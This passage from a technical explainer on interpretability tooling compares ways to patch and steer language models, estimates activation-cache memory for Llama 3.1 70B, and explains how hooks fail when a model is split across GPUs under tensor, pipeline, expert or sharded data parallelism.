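| Form | What the user can save | What remains after the run | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | the script | the hook, until the user removes it | gradients work; the user writes the training loop |
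| Trace (nnsight 0.5 or later) | the script | no active edit | gradients work; the user writes the training loop |
| Configuration (pyvene) | the configuration and any learned weights | a wrapper around the model | built-in trainable types and training loop |
| Model rewrite (Penzai) | the printed structure, with the weights stored separately | a second model | gradients work; basic training tools included |

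The pyvene wrapper doesn't change the model's output when the user calls the model directly. In Wu's steering example, Wu wraps Llama, then gets the ordinary answer from the original object and the steered answer from the wrapper.

Penzai's copies need more care during training. Its layers can't change after they are created, but the parameters inside them can, and several layers can share one parameter. Training an edited copy that shares parameters with the original would therefore change the original's behaviour too. The user can freeze the parameters first, which turns them into fixed arrays.

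For a single ablation, a hook or a trace takes the least work. A configuration is more useful if the researcher wants to train the edit or send it to someone else. Penzai's form is the easiest to inspect because the edit is visible in the model, but this only helps if the model family has already been converted.

### Murano and the rest of the experiment

An experiment also includes prompts, measurements and the order of operations, which none of these four forms fully records. Murano, the framework behind the repeated truth experiment, organizes them as a pipeline of steps. It runs on nnterp, which runs on nnsight, so it supports only models that nnterp supports.

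Each step in Murano declares the named results it needs and produces. One step might load prompts, a second record activations and a third compute a steering vector. Before running a step, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared types. Murano also has a common notation for places in the model. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. Only one of the current operations accepts the query part of that address.

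Murano's pipeline keeps its results in a shared container, which can hold prompts, activations, logits and generated text. A Save step writes to disk the results whose type has a storage format in Murano and skips the others, usually with a warning. The settings stay in the step objects, so the researcher has to publish the script as well. pyvene's files, by contrast, contain the edit but not the data. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't mention whether a saved run includes the versions of nnsight and Transformers, which would matter because both change often.

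Their results are mixed. In the experiment on Mary and John, Murano recovered the three heads that support the right name and the two that most oppose it. The original study also described other heads that influence the three supporting heads through their queries. Patching the supporting heads' queries lowered the score for two of them, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for the third. In the truth experiment, the steering results were close to the original, but probe accuracy differed by up to 10.53 percentage points.

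The third test steered Gemma 2 2B Instruct with a sparse autoencoder feature for California. At a steering strength of 420, two of the displayed texts contained broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four repeated "California" or "Sacramento". The paper presents this as an illustration of the workflow and doesn't claim that it controls the topic.

Murano shortened the core of the head experiment from 35 statements with nnsight alone to 17, and that of the truth experiment from 14 to 10. Bayat Makou and colleagues wrote both versions themselves and left imports and shared setup out of the counts. They didn't measure how long users need, how many mistakes users make, or how much time and memory the pipelines use. Murano runs a pipeline's steps one after another and, when Nvidia's CUDA software is available, places the model on a single GPU by default. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn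 that keeping many activations can take a lot of GPU memory.

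## How much memory does an activation cache take?

The size of an activation cache is the product of five numbers:

bytes = tokens × width × layers × activation types × bytes per number

The token count is the total across all prompts, and the width is the number of values the model produces per token at the chosen place. An activation type is one quantity saved at every layer, such as the residual stream or the MLP's output.

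Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, each number takes up 2 bytes. Saving the residual stream once per layer for a prompt of 1,500 tokens therefore takes

1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 1 × 2 = 1,966,080,000 bytes

or about 1.97 GB. Other activations of the same prompt can be much larger. This table uses the shapes listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, with Llama's dimensions filled in:

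| Activation | Numbers per token and layer | Size over 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, or values | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 0.25 GB |
| Residual stream, or the output of attention or the MLP | 8,192 | 1.97 GB |
| Queries, or the averaged values of all heads | 64 × 128 = 8,192 | 1.97 GB |
| Hidden layer of the MLP | 28,672 | 6.9 GB |
| Attention probabilities, or the scores before the softmax | 64 × 1,500 = 96,000 | 23 GB |
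| Logit-lens output | 128,000 | 31 GB |
| Each head's separate contribution to the residual stream | 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 | 126 GB |

The attention probabilities are the only entry whose size per token depends on prompt length. Every head stores one number for each pair of tokens, so their total size grows with the square of the length. Beyond 128 tokens (the residual stream's width of 8,192 divided by 64 heads), they take more memory than the residual stream. At 8,192 tokens they take 687 GB, compared with 10.7 GB for the residual stream. Nearly half of these numbers are zeros because no token attends to later ones, but the tensor still stores them.

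The logit lens also takes a lot of memory, because its output at each position has one value for every token in the vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the output is almost 16 times as large as the residual stream.

A researcher who caches everything stores most of these at once. The cache might hold two snapshots of the residual stream per layer, the normalized inputs and the outputs of both blocks, the queries, keys, values and their averages, three hidden tensors from the gated MLP, and the attention scores and probabilities. For this one prompt, it would take about 83 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100, a common data-centre GPU.

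### Weights, cache or gradients?

Llama 3.1 70B is too large to load on one H100, even before any activations are cached. The model has 70.6 billion parameters, according to the Hugging Face page for a converted copy, mlx-community's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-bf16*. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 141 GB. Two H100s would leave about 19 GB for the cache and the run's working memory, which is enough to cache the residual stream but not the attention probabilities.

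The default settings can double these figures. TransformerBridge loads models in float32 unless the user passes `dtype=torch.bfloat16`, according to TransformerLens. The weights then take 282 GB, and each copy of the residual stream takes 3.9 GB.

With smaller models, the cache often exhausts GPU memory even though the weights fit. Llama-3.1-8B's weights take about 16 GB, which leaves 64 GB free on an 80 GB H100. Caching the residual stream for a 1,500-token prompt takes 0.39 GB, so about 160 such prompts would fill the remaining memory.

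The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the cache grows with the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts of 1,500 tokens, the 70B model's residual stream takes up 1.97 TB, its attention probabilities 23 TB and its logit-lens output 31 TB. Running the prompts in small batches reduces the memory each forward pass needs, but the results still accumulate if the program keeps them all in GPU memory.

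Computing gradients can exhaust the memory even if the researcher caches nothing, because PyTorch keeps the intermediate activations that the backward pass will need. Determined AI's *Activation Memory* puts this at 34 bytes per token per unit of width in each layer of a standard transformer, provided the attention code doesn't store its probabilities. For the 1,500-token prompt, this would be about 33 GB, 17 times the size of the residual-stream cache. This is a rough figure for Llama, whose layers differ somewhat from the standard ones. Unless the user freezes the weights, the backward pass also produces a gradient for each one, which takes another 141 GB.

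PyTorch tracks gradients by default, so a program can keep activations in memory even when the researcher doesn't need gradients. According to TransformerLens, storing each prompt's loss in a list also keeps all the activations used to compute it in memory. Wrapping the run in `torch.inference_mode()` prevents this, but then the researcher can't use gradients to estimate the effect of many patches at once.

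### Keeping less

The cheapest remedy is to store only what the experiment will use. For the 1,000 prompts above, these are the sizes of the residual-stream cache:

| Selection | Size |
|---|---|
| All layers, all tokens | 1.97 TB |
| One layer, all tokens | 24.6 GB |
| All layers, last token | 1.31 GB |
| One layer, last token | 16.4 MB |

The truth experiment on LLaMA-2-13B needed only the last of these selections, one layer at the final token of each statement.

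Selecting a layer can also save computing time. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses `names_filter` and `stop_at_layer` to collect only the first layer's attention probabilities. On the 70B model, this would reduce the stored attention probabilities from 23 GB to 288 MB and skip 79 of the 80 layers.

Saving only selected positions may not reduce memory use. In PyTorch, `x[:, -1]` is a view that shares the original tensor's memory, so a hook that saves this slice keeps all 1,500 positions in memory, even though the saved tensor appears to contain only one. Saving `x[:, -1].clone()` instead makes a small copy and lets PyTorch free the original tensor.

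With a selective cache, a researcher has to run the model again for any analysis that needs activations they didn't store. Some of the analysis functions in TransformerLens' ActivationCache also break if the cache is incomplete.

### Moving the cache off the GPU

A researcher who needs all the activations can store them in the computer's main memory. TransformerLens can move a finished cache there with `cache.to("cpu")`, though its documentation warns that later operations will be much slower. If the GPU runs out of memory before the cache is finished, the hook has to copy each tensor to main memory as soon as the model produces it. TransformerBridge's `run_with_cache` accepts `device="cpu"` to store cached tensors there.

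Copying activations from the GPU to main memory takes time because the connection between them is slow. According to NVIDIA, an H100 reads its own memory at 3.35 TB per second, while its PCIe link carries 128 GB per second in both directions combined, so a one-way copy gets at most half of that. The residual stream of the 1,500-token prompt takes at least 31 milliseconds to copy, and the attention probabilities take at least 0.36 seconds. The forward pass itself needs about two operations per weight and token, which takes at least 0.2 seconds at the H100's peak speed. Copying the residual stream therefore adds fairly little time, but copying the attention probabilities can take longer than the forward pass that computes them.

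At 1.97 TB, the cache is also too large for most servers' main memory, so the next option is disk, which is even slower but lets several experiments use the same activations. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. That is about 56,000 times the size of the residual-stream cache for the 1,000 prompts, although the announcement doesn't specify how much of the data was activations.

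### Using fewer bits

Lower precision can shrink both the weights and the cache, but lowering only the cache's precision doesn't change the model's behaviour. If the model runs in bfloat16, rounding the stored activations to 8 bits halves the cache and makes the saved values less precise.

Reducing the precision of the weights saves memory but changes the model. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, which uses 8-bit weights and activations in the linear operations of each layer, needs about half the memory of the original. At 4 bits, the weights of a 70B model take 35 GB, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026), and would fit on one H100. But the activations would differ slightly, so the researcher would have to test whether a probe or steering vector from one version works in the other.

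### Computing the result during the run

Many studies store terabytes of activations only to average them. A hook can do the averaging while the model runs. This code computes the mean residual stream at the last token for every layer, with `bridge` as the loaded 70B model:

```
sums = torch.zeros(80, 8192)

def add_last(x, hook):
    sums[hook.layer()] += x[0, -1].float().cpu()

hooks = [(f"blocks.{i}.hook_in", add_last) for i in range(80)]
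with torch.no_grad():
    for prompt in prompts:
        bridge.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=hooks)

means = sums / len(prompts)
```

The tensor `sums` takes up 2.6 MB regardless of the number of prompts. Running the loop once on true statements and once on false ones would give the truth vector for every layer.

The conversion with `.float()` matters because a bfloat16 number has only about eight significant bits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If every prompt contributed the value 1, a running sum in bfloat16 would stop growing at 256, and the mean over 1,000 prompts would be 0.256 instead of 1.

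The same method works for attention. The TransformerLens notebook uses it to find induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The notebook feeds GPT-2 small ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. A hook measures each head's attention to the token 49 places back and keeps only the average, which leaves 144 numbers, one per head, instead of 14.4 million attention probabilities.

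The drawback is that the activations for individual examples aren't kept. If the mean looks odd, the researcher can't check whether a few unusual prompts caused it, and computing another statistic requires running the model again.

### Postponing the vocabulary projection

For the logit lens, the researcher can store the vectors of 8,192 numbers during the run and multiply them by the unembedding matrix afterwards, one layer at a time. Each layer's scores for 1,500 tokens take 384 MB. Once the program has picked the few highest-ranked tokens, it can delete the scores and go on to the next layer. This avoids holding all 31 GB of scores in memory at once, but the researcher loses the scores of all the other tokens.

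Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, used this approach for Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs with 48 GB each. They relied on tensor parallelism, which splits the weight matrices inside each layer across the GPUs. The procedure is:

1. Wrap the chosen layers so that they expose the outputs of attention, the MLP and the whole layer.
2. Generate text as usual, reusing the keys and values of earlier tokens. At each step, save only the vectors for the newest token.
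3. After the last step, apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to all saved vectors of a given layer and type together.
4. Keep the top few tokens with their probabilities and write them to a file.

Once the weights are loaded, the four GPUs have about 51 GB left between them. For 1,500 tokens, the three kinds of saved vectors take up 5.9 GB, whereas the complete logit-lens output for all three would need 92 GB. On these figures, the run fits only if the projection is postponed. However, the method doesn't save vectors for the prompt's earlier tokens, so its files couldn't supply the activation of a landmark's name for a patching experiment.

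Desai and colleagues apply the softmax only to the top few tokens, so the probabilities in the output are higher than the true ones. If the top three tokens at some layer have true probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the output shows 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This can make a layer's prediction look much more certain than it is. Saving one extra number per vector, the softmax denominator over the whole vocabulary, would make it possible to recover the true probabilities.

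### How much faster and smaller?

Desai and colleagues claim that their design reduces activation memory by a factor of up to 7 and increases speed by a factor of up to 41. They publish no table of measured memory use, so it isn't clear what the factor of 7 compares. Based on the ratio of vocabulary size to model width, the stored tensors alone would be almost 16 times smaller on the 70B model.

Speed measurements are available only for Llama-3.1-8B, where generating 500 tokens took 20 seconds with the new method and 833 seconds with the baseline. The baseline, the researchers' own reimplementation of LogitLens4LLMs, runs the model again for every layer. Since the model has 32 layers, these repeated passes could account for most of the speedup.

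Other libraries don't repeat the work in this way. TransformerBridge, for example, can generate a text and then fill a cache for all layers with one extra forward pass. Desai and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a tool, which would probably show a much smaller advantage.

The paper's table of average speeds for five models can't be used as evidence because its caption still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results". A separate runtime table has no such note, but it lists 61.3 seconds for 1,500 tokens on the 70B model, while the text gives 75 seconds. Only the 75-second figure matches the stated speed of 20 tokens per second. The abstract gives a range of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the speeds in the runtime table range from 16.7 to 27.8.

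Desai and colleagues also used their wrappers for steering, which adds hardly any memory because a steering vector for one layer of the 70B model takes 16 KB. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking, and report that the preference for the target answer rose steadily with the strength of the vector, most clearly around layer 35 of the 70B model. But their results table also lists layers 35 and 62 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers, so at least those rows must be wrong. Anyone building on the steering results should first reproduce them with the released code.

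## Why does single-GPU code fail when the model is split across GPUs?

A hook written for one GPU relies on all tensors being in the same memory and on each tensor being complete. Splitting the model breaks the first assumption and often the second. In the simplest arrangement, one Python process controls all the GPUs and puts whole layers on each, and most hooks need only small changes. Most other arrangements run one process per GPU. Each process, called a rank, runs its own copy of the researcher's code on its own part of the model or the data. A line that worked on one GPU can then raise an error, return a wrong number without warning, or hang.

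### Whole layers on different GPUs

Hugging Face's Transformers library splits a model by layers when the user loads it with `device_map="auto"`. On two GPUs, Llama 3.1 70B might have layers 0 to 39 on the first and layers 40 to 79 on the second. Accelerate, a companion library, adds its own hooks to move activations between GPUs during the forward pass, according to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu` module. Layer 40 can't start until layer 39 has finished, so the second GPU adds memory but doesn't make a single batch faster.

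A researcher's hook still runs at every layer and receives the whole activation. It fails if it combines that activation with a tensor on another GPU, such as a steering vector. The repair is to move the vector first:

```
def steer(module, args, output):
    return output + vector.to(output.device)
```

A user on Hugging Face's forum split Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, across two A100 GPUs and attached a hook to every module. The hook printed names for all 36 layers on a single GPU, but only for layers 0 to 15 on two. Someone replied in the thread, *Model not using all attention layers while inferencing on device_map="auto"*, that hooks do run on every layer, but this one mixed tensors from both GPUs. An error at the first layer on the second GPU would explain why the names stopped after layer 15.

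A leftover line from single-GPU code can also cause a cross-device error. In *What's the right way to do GPU paralellism for inference*, a user traced one to a forgotten `.to('cuda')`, the PyTorch call for moving a whole model to one GPU.

Sometimes the model's own code assumes a single GPU. *Multi-GPU inference requires 6 patches to modeling_zaya.py*, by the user trohrbaugh, lists six places where the code for ZAYA, a mixture-of-experts model from Zyphra, made this assumption, including the embedding lookup and the indices that route tokens to experts. Zyphra thanked trohrbaugh for the fixes but recommended running the model with vLLM.

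These faults stop the run, but others can let it continue with wrong output. In *GPTBigCode gives garbled output on Nvidia A10G*, a user got nonsense text from a split model and attributed it to hardware on which GPUs couldn't write directly to each other's memory. vLLM worked on the same machine after the user turned off direct transfers between GPUs, but the same setting had no effect with `device_map`. Before a long experiment on an unfamiliar machine, it is worth running a small model on one GPU and then on two, and comparing the activations.

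### An MLP on two GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so all GPUs work on the same tokens at once. In an MLP, each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix A and the matching rows of the second matrix B. vLLM describes this scheme for Llama's MLP. The nonlinear function f acts on each hidden neuron separately, so the result is the same as on one GPU:

f(xA)B = f(xA₀)B₀ + f(xA₁)B₁

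GPU 0 computes the first term and GPU 1 computes the second. An operation called all-reduce then adds the two terms and gives both GPUs the total.

A small example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Let A be the identity matrix, let f be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let B have rows (3, 1) and (1, 4). Both GPUs receive the input (1, 2).

1. GPU 0 computes the first hidden neuron, which is 1. GPU 1 computes the second, which is 2.
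2. GPU 0 multiplies its value by its row of B and gets 1 × (3, 1) = (3, 1). GPU 1 gets 2 × (1, 4) = (2, 8).
3. The all-reduce adds these partial outputs, and both GPUs now hold (5, 9).

A researcher wants to add the steering vector (1, 1) to the MLP's output, so the right answer is (6, 10). The result depends on where the code adds the vector:

| Where the code adds (1, 1) | Result on GPU 0 | Result on GPU 1 |
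|---|---|---|
| Before the all-reduce, on both GPUs | (7, 11) | (7, 11) |
| Before the all-reduce, on GPU 0 only | (6, 10) | (6, 10) |
| After the all-reduce, on GPU 0 only | (6, 10) | (5, 9) |
| After the all-reduce, on both GPUs | (6, 10) | (6, 10) |

In the first row, the all-reduce adds the vector twice. On eight GPUs it would add the vector eight times, so a steering strength tuned on one GPU would be eight times too large. If the model then wrote gibberish, the researcher might blame the vector rather than the repeated addition.

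The failure in the third row is harder to notice because each GPU holds a plausible tensor. Suppose the next layer is the same MLP, leaving out normalization and the residual connection. GPU 0 computes its neuron from the steered vector and gets 6 × (3, 1) = (18, 6), while GPU 1 uses the unsteered vector and gets 9 × (1, 4) = (9, 36). The sum is (27, 42), but the correct result is (28, 46) with steering and (24, 41) without it. Only half the neurons received the steered vector, which can't happen when the model runs on one GPU.

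Whether a hook fires before or after the all-reduce depends on the software. If the all-reduce is part of the module's forward() function, a forward hook on that module receives the total. If the all-reduce runs later, the hook receives a partial output with the same shape as the total.

Hidden neurons have a different problem. Each GPU counts its own neurons from zero, so neuron 0 on GPU 1 is neuron 1 of the full model. In general, if each rank holds m consecutive neurons,

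full index = rank × m + local index

The edit that made Llama-3.1-8B answer "lie" instead of "truth" set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 of one MLP to 10. That MLP has 14,336 hidden neurons, so splitting it evenly across two GPUs puts 7,168 on each. Neurons 394 and 5490 are on GPU 0, and neuron 8929 is on GPU 1 at local index 1761. The single-GPU code would stop with an error on both GPUs because index 8929 is out of range. If the edit set only the first two neurons, the code would run, but it would also overwrite two unrelated neurons, 7562 and 12658, which have local indices 394 and 5490 on GPU 1.

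### Complete copies, shards and partial sums

Under tensor parallelism, every activation is in one of three states. Each rank has a complete copy, a shard (its own part of the tensor) or a partial sum. PyTorch's DTensor class, which represents tensors spread over several ranks, calls these states Replicate, Shard and Partial. For a standard transformer they are:

| Activation | What each rank holds | How to read it | How to add a vector |
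|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, and the normalized input to each block | complete copy | take it from any rank | on every rank |
| Queries, keys, values, attention probabilities, averaged values | shard with its own heads | join along the head axis | each rank adds its own part |
| Hidden layer of the MLP | shard with its own neurons | join along the neuron axis | each rank adds its own part |
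| Output of attention or the MLP, before the all-reduce | partial sum | add over the ranks | on one rank only |
| The same output, after the all-reduce | complete copy | take it from any rank | on every rank |
| Logits | usually a shard of the vocabulary | join along the vocabulary axis | each rank adds its own part |

Between transformer blocks, some software also splits the residual stream across GPUs by token to save memory. Each rank then holds only some of the token positions, and may not hold the one the researcher wants.

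A researcher can check an activation's shape and values to tell whether it is a shard, a complete copy or a partial sum. If its last dimension or number of heads is smaller than in the full model, it is a shard. If the shape matches the full model, the researcher can compare the values on two ranks. Equal values mean that each rank holds a complete copy, while different values usually mean that each holds a partial sum.

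Partial sums allow some measurements without communication at every step. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) scores the two partial outputs above as 2 and −6, which add up to −4, the score of the full output (5, 9). Each rank can therefore send one number instead of a vector. If the probe has a bias, the code should add it only once. Vector lengths can't be added this way. The partial outputs have lengths of about 3.2 and 8.2, which add up to 11.4, but the full output has a length of about 10.3.

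Zeroing or doubling a partial sum works if every rank does it, but replacing it with a cached activation doesn't, because the all-reduce would add up several copies of the replacement. Adding random noise makes even complete copies of an activation disagree unless all ranks draw the same numbers, as in the third row of the steering example.

Saving activations can also go wrong because every rank runs the same hook. If the hook writes to `layer5.pt`, all ranks write to that file. This is merely wasteful for the residual stream, provided the writes don't collide, but for the MLP's hidden layer, the file ends up with only the neurons of whichever rank wrote last. Putting the rank number in the file name avoids the problem.

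### When a tool must gather and split again

Each rank can zero a chosen neuron or add its part of a vector on its own, provided the code uses the right local index. But an edit that depends on other neurons needs the whole tensor. For example, keeping only the largest hidden neuron and zeroing the rest should change the small MLP's hidden values from (1, 2) to (0, 2) and its output from (5, 9) to (2, 8). If each GPU applies the rule to its own shard, it keeps the one neuron it holds, and the output stays at (5, 9).

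The tool first has to gather the shards, then edit the whole tensor and give each rank its own part back:

```
def keep_largest(module, args, output):   # this rank's neurons
    parts = [torch.empty_like(output) for _ in range(n_ranks)]
    dist.all_gather(parts, output)
    full = torch.cat(parts, dim=-1)
    full = full * (full == full.amax(-1, keepdim=True))
    return full.chunk(n_ranks, dim=-1)[rank].contiguous()
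```

Here `dist` is PyTorch's `torch.distributed` module. All ranks have to reach the `all_gather` line, so if a researcher runs the hook only on rank 0 to avoid duplicate output, rank 0 waits for the others and the run hangs. The standard `all_gather` also doesn't carry gradients back to the other ranks, so gradient-based methods need a version that does.

The same procedure applies to a learned rotation of the MLP's hidden layer and to a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer, since each of the autoencoder's features can depend on any neuron. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream needs no gathering because every GPU already has all of the stream's values. For Llama 3.1 70B and a prompt of 1,500 tokens, gathering the hidden layer of one MLP produces an 86 MB tensor on every GPU.

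When the software computes queries, keys and values with a single fused matrix, the tool also has to separate the three parts of each GPU's output before joining them across GPUs. For example, if Llama-3.1-8B runs on two GPUs, each GPU produces 2,048 query numbers, 512 key numbers and 512 value numbers, in that order. Joining the two outputs end to end would put the first GPU's keys and values between the two sets of queries. If there are more GPUs than key-value heads, several GPUs usually hold the same head, and joining their outputs would also duplicate it.

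Tensor parallelism needs fast connections between GPUs because they have to combine their results in every layer. A layer normally has one all-reduce after attention and one after the MLP, so the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B have 160. For 1,500 tokens in bfloat16, each all-reduce sums a 24.6 MB tensor, for a total of 3.9 GB per forward pass. Hugging Face's *Tensor parallelism* says the method needs fast communication within a machine.

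### Patches between pipeline stages

Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different ranks. After running its last layer, each rank sends the residual stream to the next rank. With four stages, Llama 3.1 70B needs three transfers of 24.6 MB each, or 74 MB in total. The placement resembles `device_map`, but each stage is a separate process, and the software passes several small batches through the stages at once to keep all GPUs busy.

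Within a pipeline stage, the activations are complete, so an ordinary hook works. Many patches also need no communication between GPUs. If a researcher caches layer 10's activations on a clean prompt and restores them at layer 10 on a corrupted one, the same rank runs that layer both times and still has the cached tensor.

With 20 layers per stage, layer 10 belongs to rank 0 and layer 50 to rank 2, so copying layer 10's output into layer 50 requires communication between processes. Under `device_map`, a single `.to()` would be enough, but here the variable on rank 0 doesn't exist in rank 2's process. Rank 0 has to send the tensor, and rank 2 has to receive it before layer 50 can continue. If rank 0 never sends it, rank 2 waits forever.

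The logit lens also needs data from more than one pipeline stage, because it applies the unembedding matrix, which is normally on the last rank, to activations from earlier layers. The tool can either send a middle layer's activations to the last rank or keep a copy of the matrix on every rank. For Llama 3.1 70B, the activations take 16 KB per token and each copy of the matrix takes about 2.1 GB, so sending the activations moves less data for fewer than about 128,000 tokens.

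Splitting a batch into small batches can break patches that copy activations from one prompt to another. The plain hook that moved the Colosseum's vector into the Louvre prompt copied row 0 of a batch to row 1. If the pipeline puts the two prompts in different small batches, the hook runs once for each and never has both rows at once. The tool then has to store the Colosseum's vector until the Louvre prompt arrives.

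Large models often combine both methods. vLLM's rule of thumb is to use tensor parallelism within a machine and pipeline parallelism between machines when the connections are slow. With this setup on two machines with eight GPUs each, the second machine would hold eight copies of the residual stream after layer 50 of an 80-layer model, and the first would hold none. A steering hook for that layer has to run on exactly the eight ranks that hold those copies.

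### Experts receive only some of the tokens

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. A small network called the router picks the experts for each token. The software then sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold those experts and returns the results.

Suppose a prompt has five tokens, and the router sends tokens 0 and 3 to an expert on GPU 0 and tokens 1, 2 and 4 to an expert on GPU 1. A hook on the second expert receives a tensor with three rows, and row 1 holds token 2. An edit meant for token 1 would change token 2 if it used the token's position as the row index. To find the right row, the hook needs the router's list of assignments. In a larger batch, the rows can also come from other prompts or other GPUs.

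Experts can receive uneven numbers of tokens even on one GPU, but there a hook can look up the tokens' original positions in the same process. With expert parallelism, those positions may be on another rank. An expert that gets no tokens may not run, and then its hook never fires.

Patching is also harder because an edit in an earlier layer can change which experts the router chooses. If the router sends the last token to expert 7 in the clean run and to expert 12 in the corrupted run, expert 7's clean activation has no matching row to replace in the corrupted run. Steering is affected too, because the model multiplies each expert's output by a router weight. If that weight is 0.6, adding a vector v to the expert's output changes the layer's output by only 0.6v. Patching the combined output of all experts avoids these problems because it has one row per token, but it can't show which expert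 mattered.

### Complete models and gathered weights

Data parallelism gives every rank a complete copy of the model and different prompts. It speeds up caching but doesn't help with a model that is too large for one GPU. Hooks on each rank receive complete activations for that rank's prompts, so the main risk is in combining results across ranks. If three prompts on rank 0 have a mean activation of 2 and one prompt on rank 1 has an activation of 6, the overall mean is 3, but averaging the two ranks' means gives 4. The ranks should exchange sums and counts so that the overall mean can be computed correctly.

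Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also gives each rank its own prompts, but each rank permanently stores only a shard of the weights. Just before a layer runs, the ranks exchange their shards so that each has the layer's full matrices, and afterwards each rank discards the shards it received. Each rank's activations are complete, so activation hooks work as they do under data parallelism.

Code that reads a layer's weights may fail because each GPU holds only a shard of them except while that layer is running. This affects TransformerLens's weight folding and centring, and any hook that calls the unembedding from a middle layer. All GPUs must also run the same number of forward passes, because if one runs out of prompts early, the others wait for its shards.

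FSDP is a poor fit for generating text. On four GPUs, each rank must receive about 106 GB of Llama 3.1 70B's weights for every forward pass. That may be acceptable for a large batch of long prompts, but generation needs a new pass for each token, which repeats the transfer every time.

### The n_devices option in TransformerLens 2

TransformerLens 2 could split HookedTransformer across several GPUs. The user passed `n_devices`, and the library put consecutive layers on each GPU within one process, much as `device_map` does.

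The placement function reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/utilities/devices.py* divided the number of layers by the number of GPUs and rounded down to get the number of layers per GPU. For an 80-layer model on three GPUs, that gives 26. Layers 0 to 77 fill GPUs 0, 1 and 2, and the formula sends layers 78 and 79 to GPU 3, which doesn't exist. Four GPUs would work because 80 is divisible by 4.

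Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists a bug report from early 2025, number 837, titled "Multi-GPU device ordinal issue". A device ordinal is a GPU's number, so the rounding fault could cause this type of error, but so could other placement mistakes. The developers labelled the bug highly complex.

Version 2.14.0 soon added a new way to select devices. Its release note described multi-GPU support as much more robust "but still experimental" and didn't mention bug 837. The old function now carries a notice that it ignored some factors relevant to multiple GPUs and would be removed in version 3.0. It was still in the documentation on 29 May 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 was released.

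The replacement for the old function finds the GPU with the most free memory. This should make better use of GPUs with uneven memory, but it doesn't guarantee that neighbouring layers end up on the same GPU. Every change of GPU between layers requires another transfer.

### What has shipped since version 3.0

TransformerBridge came out in April 2026 without an `n_devices` option. Larson wrote that the design was still undecided because the bridge could leave some of the work to Hugging Face. He expected multi-device loading within three months.

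The loading options arrived well within that time. By 29 May, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module* listed `device_map`, `n_devices` and `max_memory`. A user can now load a large model like this:

```
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B",
    dtype=torch.bfloat16,
    n_devices=4)
```

The bridge turns `n_devices=4` into Hugging Face's "balanced" device map and limits it to GPUs 0 to 3. Users can pass their own map, or set a memory limit for each GPU to leave room for a cache. They can't combine `device_map` with the older `device` option. The bridge also accepts a model that the user has already split, and gets the number of GPUs from its device map, according to TransformerLens.

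Input tokens have to start on the GPU that holds the embedding. The bridge looks up the embedding's location through the Hugging Face model instead of using the first entry in the device map, because in a model such as LLaVA that entry can be the image encoder.

The multi-GPU testing harness for the bridge came later than the options. It was in the repository by early September, as part of a change called "Multigpu boot transformers" that also fixed several bugs (TransformerLens). Anyone who used the feature between May and August should probably update and repeat a few runs.

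The documentation is inconsistent about multi-GPU loading. The migration guide still says that `n_devices` is gone and that multi-GPU loading is being worked out (TransformerLens), even though it lists more than 50 supported architectures and so is newer than the 3.0 announcement. The reference page for `boot_transformers` is more reliable, and `help(TransformerBridge.boot_transformers)` shows which arguments the installed version accepts.

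All of these options place whole layers on GPUs. The loading function has no argument for tensor parallelism, so extra GPUs give the bridge more memory but don't share the computation of a single layer. The bridge's hooks receive complete activations, which the cache leaves spread across several GPUs. To stack or add activations from all layers, a researcher first has to move them to one device, for instance with the `device="cpu"` option.

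### nnsight and pyvene

nnsight and pyvene both run Hugging Face's model code, so they inherit `device_map` without a placement system of their own. nnsight passes the option on when it loads a model, while pyvene takes a model that the user has already loaded. The one-process rules apply to both. This nnsight trace adds an early layer's output to a much later one:

```
with model.trace(prompt):
    early = layers[3].output
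    late = layers[60].output
    layers[60].output = late + early.to(late.device)
```

Without `.to(late.device)`, the trace works on one GPU but fails when the two layers are on different GPUs. An ordinary pyvene patch from a source prompt to the same layer of a base prompt doesn't need this call. If an intervention has trained weights, such as the matrix R in distributed alignment search, those weights must be on the same GPU as the layer it edits. A configuration that edits layers on several GPUs must therefore spread its interventions across those GPUs.

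Hugging Face can also load some models with tensor parallelism. The user sets `tp_plan="auto"` instead of `device_map="auto"`, as Hugging Face's *Distributed GPU inference* describes for version 4.50, and starts one process per GPU. An nnsight trace or a pyvene intervention would then run once in every process and might receive only a shard of the activation. Wrapping the model with either library doesn't by itself gather the shards.

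### Sharded arrays in Penzai

Penzai runs on JAX, which handles most of this bookkeeping for researchers. A JAX array can span several devices and still behave as one array in the user's code. The user specifies how to divide the array, and the compiler adds the communication needed between devices.

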